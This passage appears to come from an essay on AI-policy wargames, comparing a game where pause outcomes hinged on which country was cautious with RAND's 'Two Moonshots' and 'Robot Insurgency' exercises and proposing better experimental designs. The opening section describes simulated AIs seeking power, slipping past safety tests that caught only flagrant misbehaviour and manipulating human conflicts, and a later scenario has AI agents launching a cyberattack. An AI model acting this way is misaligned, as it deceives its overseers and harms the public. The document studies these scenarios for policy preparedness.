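The leverage explanation is plausible, but one person's account of two games can't establish it. The games differed in more than which country was cautious. The AIs' goals came from a new draw each time, and a different draw might have let people win the second game or lose the first. China also refused to accept American dominance, a condition that went beyond giving it the American attitude. The participant kept the players' names and their own role confidential, so readers can't tell how much individual players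 influenced the result.

Several events in the second game had little to do with China's bargaining position. The AIs sought power within certain ethical limits, and the American companies missed this because their safety tests checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. The AIs were also persuasive advisers and exploited conflicts between people. The participant wasn't sure real AI systems would be as persuasive. With less persuasive AIs, the human side might have survived without a pause.

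China may also have played badly. The participant reports another person's view that it could have been more aggressive, although the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence and left little time to act. Someone who joined the later discussion of the game suggested trying again with a China that pushed for a deal early. An organiser who assigns a disposition can tell a player to be competent but can't ensure it, so a poor result may reflect the role, the attitude or the player.

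Repeated games could help separate these explanations. An organiser could keep the AIs' goals the same, give the cautious briefing to the United States in half the games and to China in the other half, and assign players to roles at random. If pauses still succeeded much more often when the United States was the cautious side, leverage would be a stronger explanation. A third version, in which China was the cautious side but had as much computing power as the United States, would test that explanation more directly.

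### A rival written into the briefing

RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise fixes more of the rival's conduct. It belongs to a series called Day After AGI, in which participants act as senior American officials advising the president during an AI crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *Infinite Potential*, a report on a related scenario. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation needed and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a prewritten scenario, they discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared, and a second briefing adds new developments.

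*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after crossing a performance threshold that it says represents AGI. Nobody plays China, and its programme is part of the scenario.

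Giving all the groups the same basic news about China makes it easier to study how the American side reasons. Predd and colleagues found that participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured measures to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

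The recommendations also depended on whether participants thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Even with an intelligence report on China's plans, participants asked whether China could really reach AGI in a year and whether the American company had really reached it already.

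These findings help show which beliefs matter in such a debate, but not how common each view is among officials. RAND chose participants for their experience and knowledge, and their views may have shifted during the discussion. The prepared courses of action could also have steered them towards some options, much as a short list of scripts limits the results a race model can produce. Girven, who writes for the RAND team, says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. By his count, the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios when it published the Two Moonshots report, and RAND now puts the total in the hundreds.

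Two Moonshots has only one version of China, so it can't show how a different version would have changed the advice. The related scenario, "Robot Insurgency", gives some indication. It begins with a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response, perhaps including moves to pre-empt China around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to secure networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. The second briefing reveals that AI agents carried out the attack, so a group that had mobilised against China in the first turn would then need China's help.

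### An offer that nobody can accept

Some participants in Two Moonshots recommended seeking an understanding with China, but the exercise can't show whether China would have agreed, because there is no Chinese player and the second briefing concerns an American company. It also can't show whether a threat would make China slow down, or whether more American spending would lead China to spend more. Participants can only argue about what China would do, which is useful for discovering their assumptions but doesn't test them.

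RAND could write two versions of the second briefing, one where China welcomes an American offer and one where it refuses, and assign them to groups at random. This would show how American advisers react to each answer. It wouldn't show which answer to expect from China, because RAND would have written both.

To learn more about how China might respond, the organisers would need a second room of people playing China, preferably people who know its government well. They could brief some of these teams to put safety first and others to put winning first, then send each the same American offer. If even the teams told to put winning first accepted, the offer would look promising. If only the safety-minded teams accepted, its success would depend on an attitude that American officials can't observe directly. Such an exercise would take more people and probably more time than the two-hour format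 RAND designed to be easy to repeat, and it would still provide evidence only about people playing China, not about China's leaders.
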